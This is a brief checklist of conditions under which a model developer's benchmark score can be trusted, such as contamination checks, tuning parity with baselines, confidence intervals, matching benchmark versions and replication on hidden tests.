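- The developer names the data behind each choice of checkpoint, prompt and threshold, and none of those questions is in the test.
- The report gives the rule for finding overlap, the number of items removed and the training data searched. It also says what the developer knows about the base model's data.
- It states how many configurations the developer compared, and the baseline received similar tuning.
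- The score comes with the number of test questions and an interval that covers the choice of questions.
- The benchmark's version, subsets and method of averaging match those of the scores beside it.
- The gain also appears on a newer or hidden test with different prompts, or in the use for which the developer recommends the model.
- Outsiders can inspect the training data, or at least run the model.
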